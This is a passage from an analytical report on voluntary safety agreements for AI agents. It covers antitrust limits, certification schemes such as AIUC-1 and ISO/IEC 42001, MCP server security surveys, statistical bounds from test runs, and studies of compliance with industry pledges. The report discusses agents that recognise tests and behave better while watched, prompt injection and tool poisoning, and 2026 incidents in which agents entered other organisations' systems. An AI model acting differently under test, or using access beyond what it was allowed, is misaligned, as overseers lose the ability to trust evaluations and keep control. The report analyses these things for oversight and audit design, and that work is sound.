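| An attack that works on several companies' agents | Low | Describe the attack and the fix, and warn non-members too |
| A method for testing containment | Low | Publish it and let anyone use it |
| Numbers and types of incidents | Moderate | Have an independent body collect the figures and combine them |
| The cost of safeguards for a particular product | High | Keep it out of the discussion |
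| Release dates and features of future models | High | Keep them out of the discussion |
| An agreement to delay or limit training | Highest | Ask for legislation |

Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" and the proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for an industry limit on development both come close to the last row. Amodei has acknowledged the problem and said the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The newsletter also reports a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

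The executives' posts look like weak evidence for that claim. After Amodei published his essay, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but rivals can share an opinion without having made an agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman went further and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, which didn't limit either company's products. Minutes of a private meeting about training schedules would be stronger evidence.

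#### Is a waiver necessary?

OpenAI thinks the companies don't need a waiver. This is probably right for the first two rows of the table, since companies in many industries already share security warnings and test methods. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. OpenAI's view is much harder to defend for an agreed slowdown.

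The government also can't fully protect companies by promising not to sue. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the sentence about regular meetings could be the most important part of the Accord if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. The sentence may help show that the meetings have a legitimate purpose, but it is unlikely to stop a private lawsuit, because a president can't suspend the Sherman Act by signing a statement.

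Congress could provide legal protection, but a company that plans to rely on it should check the status of the bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff before joining any talks about the pace of AI development. A 2004 statute already offers standards bodies a little help. If a body notifies the authorities of its work, a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than three times that amount. To qualify, the body needs open and balanced procedures, and the protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part.

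FINRA faces less antitrust risk. Courts have held that some conduct under close SEC supervision is outside the antitrust laws, because the SEC already weighs its effect on competition. SAFA's founders lost their best chance of similar treatment when federal oversight fell through.

Companies can reduce the remaining risk at little cost by circulating an agenda before each meeting, having an antitrust lawyer attend and sending engineers instead of sales staff. They should also publish the resulting standards, because rivals who work in secret will find it harder to argue that they were protecting the public.

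### Would the founders exclude smaller rivals?

李 reports that people in the industry worry SAFA could become a barrier to entry and leave some competitors, especially open-source developers, with little part in writing the standards. SAFA would decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers weren't expected to be in the first round, but if their models became capable enough, SAFA's standards could later apply to them, and they might have to follow rules written by three competitors.

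Cost is part of the problem. Suppose an accredited audit costs €2 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with revenue of €20 billion, but 10% for one with revenue of €20 million. If large customers began to insist on the audit, the smaller developer could lose them if it couldn't afford the audit, even if its models were just as safe.

Companies have abused safety standards before. In 1980 US makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association that published a widely used electrical safety code and vote to keep plastic conduit out of the code. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel companies' campaign as immune from antitrust law. A young AI company might not survive an eight-year wait for a similar ruling.

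SAFA would base its requirements on what a model can do. Most small companies would fall below the threshold because they build products on other firms' models or train less capable ones. A small developer above the threshold could do as much damage as a large one, so its size is no reason to exempt it. A common standard may also save a small developer money, because it could show every customer the same audit instead of answering each one's questions separately.

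The reply is good as far as it goes, but it depends on where the founders put the threshold and on who can challenge it. Both are still undecided, so companies outside SAFA have a chance to ask for a rule like this in its charter:

> SAFA MUST base each requirement on what a model can do, not on who made it. Any company subject to a requirement MUST be able to comment on the draft and appeal to a panel that includes no employees of members.

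Audit fees that rise with revenue would remove much of the cost for smaller firms. The founders may dislike subsidising competitors, but fair procedures would make their standard easier to defend in court.

### The Paris call

Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway have signed a separate pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta, which both signed the Accord, have not signed the Paris call, and neither have the US and Chinese governments.

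The Paris call is in some ways better suited to agents than the Accord. Its signatories promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, "to prevent cascading systemic risks". The Accord's four layers don't include warning outsiders or shutting systems down. The Paris signatories also promise to develop and follow common technical standards, whereas the Accord has companies meet to establish standards but doesn't clearly bind them to comply.

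Enforcement is no stronger. BetaKit says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how well they can work without the US and China. The governments that signed could use their position as customers, for example by buying only from companies that have shown they can shut their agents down. Private deployers can do the same. A supplier that has signed the Paris call will find it awkward to refuse a contract clause on stopping an agent, and the deployer can add the time limit.

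## Checking and enforcing compliance

A deployer's contract may set a time limit for stopping an agent, but the deployer must still check whether the supplier meets it. The deployer can accept the supplier's word, test the messages, read the records, test the agent itself or monitor it at work. These checks are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones cost more. None of them will change a careless supplier's behaviour unless the supplier faces consequences for a bad result.

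### Self-declaration

A self-declaration is a supplier's own statement that its product meets a standard. It is inexpensive and has some value, because a customer who relied on a false statement may have a legal claim. But it shows only that the supplier was willing to make the statement in writing.

Many developers publish very little about the safety of their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checked 30 prominent agents for 45 pieces of public information each, as of 31 December 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and nothing on third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent and not just its underlying model. Developers disclosed a safety evaluation for only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy, according to the University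 of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

These figures measure disclosure, so a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The figures are also almost a year old. Even so, a buyer can use them to work out what to ask for. HubSpot, for example, named the firm that carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on its Breeze agents, but didn't publish the method or the results. A customer could ask to read the report in confidence.

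Developers were much more willing to document their organisations. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can therefore receive many certificates that contain nothing about how the agent behaves.

### Automated conformance tests

A conformance test sends a product a fixed set of messages and compares the replies with the specification. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, and two testers should get the same result. But it checks only messages. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server that gives anyone access can pass.

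Researchers have used similar automation to look for weaknesses that a conformance test would miss. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the source code of open source servers, and *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) studied servers listed in public registries. More recently, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contacted live servers, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also attacked them. The newest survey, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), compared successive versions of servers' source code.

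| Survey | Sample | Method | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open source servers | Code analysis and an MCP scanner | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities; 5.5% had "tool poisoning", or harmful instructions in a tool's description |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 servers in six registries | Analysis of listings and code | 833 vulnerable servers; 18 with suspicious descriptions |
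| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | A connection request to each | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, July 2026 | Active tests for ten classes of weakness | 91.8% had no OAuth; 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the public registry, August 2026 | Pattern-based code scan | 9.57% were open to the network without authentication |

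The three rates for missing authentication measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Padilla counted servers without OAuth, some of which may use another kind of login. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 41% of servers had no authentication and another 29% relied on a fixed token or key, so about 70% had no OAuth. Kraishan's rate is probably lower because a registry also lists servers that run on the user's own machine, where a network login isn't needed.

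Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, so it doesn't follow that 41% of companies with MCP servers are exposing their data. One server in the sample, however, was a customer database meant for internal use, and it let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later. He takes this as a sign of deployment without security review, but short experiments that their owners had switched off would look the same.

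The results for OAuth are more worrying. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample probably overstates the problem, because the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, which may be better protected. Even so, a vendor that says on a questionnaire that it uses OAuth hasn't shown that it uses it safely.

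Automated scans also raise false alarms. Kraishan's scanner reported serious weaknesses in 11.14% of servers, but the figure fell to about 7.6% after he corrected for the scanner's measured accuracy. A contract that penalises a vendor for a scan result should therefore let the vendor contest the finding.

### Document audits and ISO/IEC 42001

In a document audit, an outsider reads a company's policies and logs and interviews its staff. This covers matters that don't appear in any message, but it relies heavily on the company's own records.

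ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system, meaning how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, reviews results and corrects mistakes. A furniture maker could hold the certificate while its AI assistant regularly paid the wrong suppliers, as long as the company recorded the errors and followed its process for handling them. The certificate is still useful, because a company that handles errors well with one agent will probably do so with the next.

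ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 (EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025)), including rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025)). It builds on an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems. These rules reduce certifiers' conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the company being certified normally pays the certifier.

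For agents, the auditor's choice of records also matters. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, advises against relying on a model's written reasoning, because it may not match how the model reached its output. The company recommends records of tool calls, permissions, human approvals and the resulting actions. This is good advice. If the assistant writes "I checked the account number", the auditor should look for the call that fetched the number on file.

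### Testing the running agent: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 combines a document audit with tests of a particular agent. It has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to a consultant's listing on AWS Marketplace. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The relevant controls are:

- **D003.1:** the agent can use only approved tools, and software validates its calls.
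- **D003.2:** the agent has limits on the rate or value of its transactions.
- **D003.3:** the company keeps records of tool calls.
- **D003.4:** a person approves sensitive actions. This is a supplemental control, which applies only if selected.
- **D004.1:** a tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope.

The finance director would probably consider D003.4 the most important of these, but a certified agent may not have it. The review of high-risk outputs (C007) and mechanisms for people to intervene (C009) are also optional. An AIUC-1 certificate alone therefore doesn't show that a clerk approves large payments, or that anyone has tested a way to interrupt them. A buyer should ask which optional controls the auditor assessed.

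To certify an agent, AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps in its controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC then tests the agent against attacks such as prompt injection, an accredited auditor assesses the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios and take place quarterly. Operational controls are reviewed annually.

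Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses its auditor. He compares this to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which implies that the vendor also pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason not to be too strict.

AIUC's position is more unusual because it wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that lenient certification would cost them money, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it insures. That argument is reasonable for insured agents, as long as AIUC keeps a substantial share of the risk. It doesn't work for a vendor that takes the certificate without the insurance, since AIUC pays nothing when that vendor's agent fails.

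| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | An organisation's management system | A named agent and the controls around it |
| Evidence | Documents, records and interviews | Documents and records, plus attacks on the agent |
| Frequency | Usually a full audit every three years, with yearly visits between | Yearly audit; tests at least quarterly |
| Who issues the certificate | A certification body | AIUC |
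| Who accredits the auditors | Usually a national accreditation body | AIUC |

Zeltser recommends checking for both certificates, since they cover different things. He also warns that AIUC-1 lets the vendor decide which agent, tools and data flows to certify. If the vendor certified an assistant with a €1,000 limit and the furniture maker raised it to €10,000, the certificate would cover a different setup from the one in use. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC similarly says that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a bank has configured the product properly.

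### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a tester gives the invoice assistant 60 test invoices and it handles all of them correctly. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of n clean runs is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ

After 60 clean runs, the tester can calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 4.9%. The true rate may be far lower, but 60 clean runs can't rule out a rate just below 4.9%, or about 490 failures in 10,000 invoices.

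Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. A tighter bound needs far more runs:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 490 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

A single failure in 60 runs raises the upper bound to about 7.7%. To get back to 0.1%, the tester would need about 4,700 runs with no further failures.

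These figures also help a buyer to interpret a claim such as "thousands of adversarial scenarios". Suppose a certifier runs 3,000 attacks, 500 for each of six kinds of risk, and the agent resists them all. The bound for each kind is about 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for all the attacks together. Attacks are also harder to handle than ordinary invoices, so the result is weak evidence of how often the assistant misreads an honest one.

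The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If all 60 invoices use the same template with different amounts, an assistant that can read one can probably read them all, and the tester has learned much less than the formula implies. A contract should specify how varied the test cases must be, as well as how many are needed.

#### Agents that recognise a test

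The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it suspected it was being tested. An agent that recognises tests might follow its limits more carefully during them than at work.

Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 600 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence of its normal behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. If it recognises every test, the 3,000 runs are compatible with any failure rate in normal use. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the assistant recognises, so more runs of the same kind won't solve the problem.

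Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers rigged the software deliberately, but training could lead an agent to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. The furniture maker can check for this in a similar way, by slipping test invoices with the same format and timing as real ones into the assistant's ordinary work and comparing the results with the vendor's laboratory tests. If the assistant does noticeably worse with the hidden invoices, the laboratory results are not a good guide to its behaviour.

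### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring follows the agent's real work, so it can catch changes that happen after a test. Kraishan found that 51.1% of MCP servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised between versions, and that 40.6% had done so silently. In addition, 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same identity in the registry, though these groups may overlap. MCP doesn't notify installed clients of such a move. If the accounting system's server moved the day after a quarterly test, the furniture maker could send its data to the new host for three months before the next test.

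A gateway could stop this by recording each server's address and tool descriptions and blocking any change until somebody approves it. AIUC recommends reassessing the agent itself after changes to its model, prompts, tools, permissions or transaction limits, among other things. Both rules are better than a fixed schedule alone because they require a check when a change could introduce new risks.

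Monitoring misses failures that the monitor was not designed to detect. A payment to the wrong supplier with a plausible invoice may raise no alarm, and the company finds out only when the right supplier complains. To catch such errors, an employee can check 300 randomly chosen payments each month. If all 300 are correct, the rate of wrong payments is probably no higher than about 1%. These checks are more useful than 300 laboratory runs because they cover real work, but any errors the employee finds have already cost money.

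### How large must a penalty be?

Birch, one of the two invented vendors of invoice assistants, could gain 0.5 by dropping its release tests while its rival Alder continued. Suppose an auditor would catch Birch 20% of the time, and Birch would then pay a penalty F. Its average penalty is 0.2F, so cheating stops being worthwhile when:

> 0.2 × F > 0.5, or F > 2.5

Auditors catch Birch one time in five, so the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. More generally, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If Birch also had to give back the 0.5 whenever an auditor caught it, a penalty above 2 would be enough.

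Better checks allow smaller penalties. If the auditor caught Birch half the time, the penalty would only have to exceed 1. Improving the checks is often easier for a drafter, since companies resist large penalties and a small vendor may be unable to pay one. But nobody knows the true chance of detection. A standards body could estimate it by planting known breaches, with the vendor's agreement, and measuring what share the auditors find.

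### Attaching consequences to a breach

#### Contracts

A customer's contract can require a certificate, name the version and set out what happens if the vendor loses it. A certificate describes the agent on the day of the test, so the contract also has to deal with changes:

> The vendor MUST notify the customer before changing the agent's model, tools or permissions, and MUST repeat the affected tests. The customer MAY suspend the agent and payments to the vendor until the customer receives satisfactory results.

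A contract clause that lets the customer withhold payment is useful because the customer can penalize the vendor without suing. But a small customer may not get a large vendor to agree to one, and a contract doesn't protect third parties whose systems the agent damages unless it says it does.

#### Insurance

An insurer can charge more for an agent with weak controls, or refuse to cover it. Observer cites the precedent of multi-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code. Insurers made it a condition of cyber insurance, and companies that wanted to stay insured adopted it.

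A company that makes a false self-declaration can also lose its insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A company that wrongly tells its insurer that a clerk approves every large payment could likewise lose its cover when it needs to make a claim.

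Insurance conditions work best when insurers have seen enough claims to know which controls reduce losses. Multi-factor authentication is a simple control against a common attack. Insurers have much less experience with agents, so they may at first reward whatever is easy to certify.

#### Procurement

A buyer can also refuse to consider vendors that lack the required evidence. If the buyer is large, the risk of losing the sale gives vendors a strong incentive to comply. The adviser in Observer wants the biggest deployers to agree on minimum terms, including independent test results relevant to the intended use, access to evidence after an incident and a right to suspend the agent. PACT AI, a group launched in summer 2026, brings deployers together with insurers, technical experts and civil society groups. Its members include Mount Sinai Health System and the US National Retail Federation.

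Buyers who compete with one another face the same antitrust limits as sellers. Publishing model terms and letting each member decide whether to use them is safer than agreeing to boycott a vendor. The furniture maker is too small to dictate terms, but it would benefit if vendors built one product to satisfy the banks and hospitals.

#### Law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires frontier model developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year to hire an independent third party for an annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

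The auditor must assess whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps (MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*). Assessing gaps could let an auditor criticise a control for being too weak, which the Accord doesn't clearly ask of its auditors. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer can presumably still pay the auditor's fee.

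The penalties look small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. If the chance of detection were 20%, a $3 million penalty would deter only violations worth less than $600,000, under half a day's revenue for the smallest company covered. A compulsory audit should raise the chance of detection, and a bad published report may hurt more than the fine. But a developer that could save $10 million by cutting its safety tests might treat the penalty as a business cost.

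In July 2026, lawyers found no equivalent audit duty in California or New York. California's governor usually signs the year's last bills in September, so a developer there should check for audit laws passed since that comparison. Federal rules could also change what developers must do in Illinois. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state can recognise federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own, and complying with those could then satisfy the corresponding duties under SB 315.

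The EU uses standards differently. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. A company that doesn't follow the standard must show in some other way that it complies with the law. Authorities can still act against a company that followed the standard if they can show that its system breaks the law.

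This gives companies a strong reason to adopt a voluntary standard and to influence what it contains. But ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and MCP conformance don't provide the presumption unless the EU lists the standard concerned. The presumption also covers only the Act's own requirements, most of which apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An assistant that pays a furniture maker's invoices probably doesn't count as high-risk, so its owner will have to rely mainly on the contract.

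## Judging whether voluntary agreements make agents safer

A company can pass every compliance check and be no safer than before it signed, because it may already have been doing what it promised. Judging an agreement therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe the second, so they estimate it, usually from similar companies that didn't sign.

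### Why incident counts can mislead

Suppose a group of companies that sell invoice assistants signs an agreement on safeguards. They have 10 serious incidents in the year before it takes effect and 7 in the year after. The drop may have causes other than the agreement, so these counts alone don't show that the agreement prevented three incidents.

One is selection, because companies choose whether to join. A careful vendor can sign with little extra work because it already has most of the safeguards, so signatories may have fewer incidents than other vendors whatever the agreement's terms. Selection can also work the other way, as with TRUSTe's privacy seal, which attracted less trustworthy websites. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the same adverse selection in industries that regulate themselves.

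The models behind the assistants also change during the year. A new model may be better at ignoring instructions hidden in an invoice, which would help vendors that signed and vendors that didn't. If incidents at similar vendors outside the agreement fell from 10 to 6, the estimated effect of the agreement would be:

> (7 − 10) − (6 − 10) = +1

So the signatories had one more incident than expected. This method, known as difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreement. Incidents also need to be measured relative to use. If the signatories' assistants handled one million invoices in the first year and two million in the second, their incidents fell from 10 to 3.5 per million, a much larger drop than in the raw count.

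A different problem is that a good agreement often makes companies more open about their incidents. If the signatories reported 40% of their incidents before the agreement and 80% afterwards, the number of reported incidents would double even if the actual number stayed the same.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 10 | 7 |
| Share reported | 40% | 80% |
| Reported incidents (average) | 4 | 5.6 |

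Actual incidents fell by 30%, but the number of reports rose by 40%. If an agreement made companies more secretive, reported incidents could fall even while actual incidents rose.

The true number of incidents is the reported number divided by the share of incidents that companies report, so we need to estimate that share. One way is to count how many of the incidents that outsiders discovered independently also appear in the companies' reports. If customers found five and the companies had reported four of them, the estimated share is about 80%. That is probably too high, since a company has little to gain from hiding an incident that its customer already knows about. The unannounced drills that test detection can give a better estimate, because they can also show whether a company reports what it finds.

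### Compliance with the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on subjects including testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 signatories on what they had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

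| Companies | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, had the lowest, 13.3%. The early signatories had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both 2023 groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the commitments better fit what the first group was already doing. This would be a selection effect, so the gap between the groups can't be read as an effect of signing early.

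Like the AI Agent Index, the study measures disclosure, so a zero may mean only that a company published no evidence. For example, a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The average score for the commitment on securing model weights is also uncertain because the paper gives it as both 17% and 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a score of zero in the text and full marks in the table.

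Some of the high scores are also easy to explain without the pledge. All 16 companies report their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to sell the models. The highest average, 92.2%, is for marking audio and images as AI-generated, but half the companies made no models that produce either and passed most of those indicators automatically.

The indicator most relevant to agents is whether a company's red teams, who try to make a model misbehave, cover all the risks named in the pledge, including "system interaction and tool use". Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. The study has no scores from before the pledge or for companies that didn't sign, so it can't establish whether the pledge led either company to test its agents more.

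### Assessments of the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

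The companies had until 10 February 2025 to publish a framework. Twelve of the 20 had done so by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing of the kind, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered only part of the subject. Around the deadline, a campaign group called the Midas Project graded the original 16 companies. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that none got better than a B− and six got an F.

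The Seoul commitments probably caused some companies to publish safety frameworks. They can't explain all twelve, because companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one before the summit. But xAI released a draft on the day of the deadline, and Meta and Microsoft published theirs the same month. No law required a framework at the time, and it is very unlikely that so many companies would have finished one in the same few weeks without the deadline.

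The published documents were often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are to be expected, because aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better with methods that a competitor had already accepted.

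Stelling and colleagues also found the wording so vague that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a commitment. The commitments use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for some of the most important decisions, including whether to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

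These grades should be read with some caution. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several graders share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Only five of the nine companies completed its survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers whose customers can download a model and add their own controls. This complaint is reasonable for some indicators, but it doesn't excuse Mistral from publishing the framework it promised in Seoul. The institute was still asking for that framework 17 months after the deadline.

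eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades also don't measure how safely a model behaves in use. The graders described companies' stated commitments as an unreliable guide to what the companies do.

### From a signature to fewer incidents

A pledge makes agents safer only if the policy a company publishes under it changes how its staff work, and that change prevents harm.

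| Stage | Example | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | A developer joins the Seoul commitments | The list of signatories | The public |
| Publish | It releases a framework with thresholds | The document | The public |
| Change a practice | It delays an agent because a test crossed a threshold | Test results, release plans and minutes from before and after | The developer |
| Reduce harm | Its agents enter fewer outside systems | Incident rates for signatories and others | Nobody, in a comparable form |

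The studies of the White House and Seoul pledges cover the first two stages well, but they cover the third only as far as companies describe their own practices, and they don't cover the fourth. This is mostly because researchers study the evidence they can get. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's staff could investigate the third stage by asking them which decisions would have gone the other way without the policy. If the staff can't name one after two years under the policy, it probably hasn't had much effect.

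### How Anthropic changed its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to include a promise to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

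Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer might not make the world safer. If it paused while rivals with weaker safeguards continued, those rivals would set the pace of development. The invented vendors Alder and Birch faced the same problem, since Alder lost money by testing alone and Birch gained from it.

The argument is serious, and a pledge that depends on what rivals do can be more credible than one that nobody expects a company to keep. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on them. The new condition is also weakest in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners, because none has a significant lead and so none would have to pause.

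According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The four companies' behaviour fits that explanation, though they may instead have reacted separately to the same competition.

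#### Revisions that readers miss

Anthropic changed its pause pledge publicly and explained the change at length, but readers are much less likely to notice smaller changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified what had changed.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Eight revisions came with the company's account of what had changed. Of all the material changes in those revisions, 64% weren't clearly identified in the accounts, and 30% weren't mentioned even in general terms. Companies left 70% of weakenings unclear, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

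Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy contained 86 material changes, and the company's announcement left 58 of them unclear. For example, Anthropic stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds required AI research to be "substantially accelerating" and gave twice the earlier rate as an example. The company removed that example, and its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

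These percentages are approximate. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification, and no other person classified the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed much more on whether a change was material and whether it weakened the commitment, so the finding that most changes weaken commitments is more reliable than the findings about how fully companies announced them.

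A company may have good reasons to revise a promise, and a pledge that nobody could ever change would attract few signatories. Drafters can instead make changes visible and slow:

> A signatory MUST publish the old and new wording of every changed commitment side by side. A change that weakens a commitment MUST NOT take effect until 90 days after publication.

The delay would give customers time to object or leave. It would also keep a company from weakening a commitment the week before releasing a model that would have breached it.

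### What the incidents of 2026 can show

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, and they had the two highest scores in the study of the White House ones. Their agents then broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The pledges weren't enough to prevent serious incidents, but it is much harder to say whether there would have been more incidents without them.

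Suppose that a serious incident in a given year is 60% likely if pledges work and 90% likely if they don't. Somebody who thought both views equally plausible and then learned of an incident should lower the chance that pledges work to:

> (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

With these invented figures, one dramatic incident lowers a neutral observer's confidence in the pledges only from 50% to 40%. An observer who believed pledges made such incidents almost impossible would have to change their mind much more.

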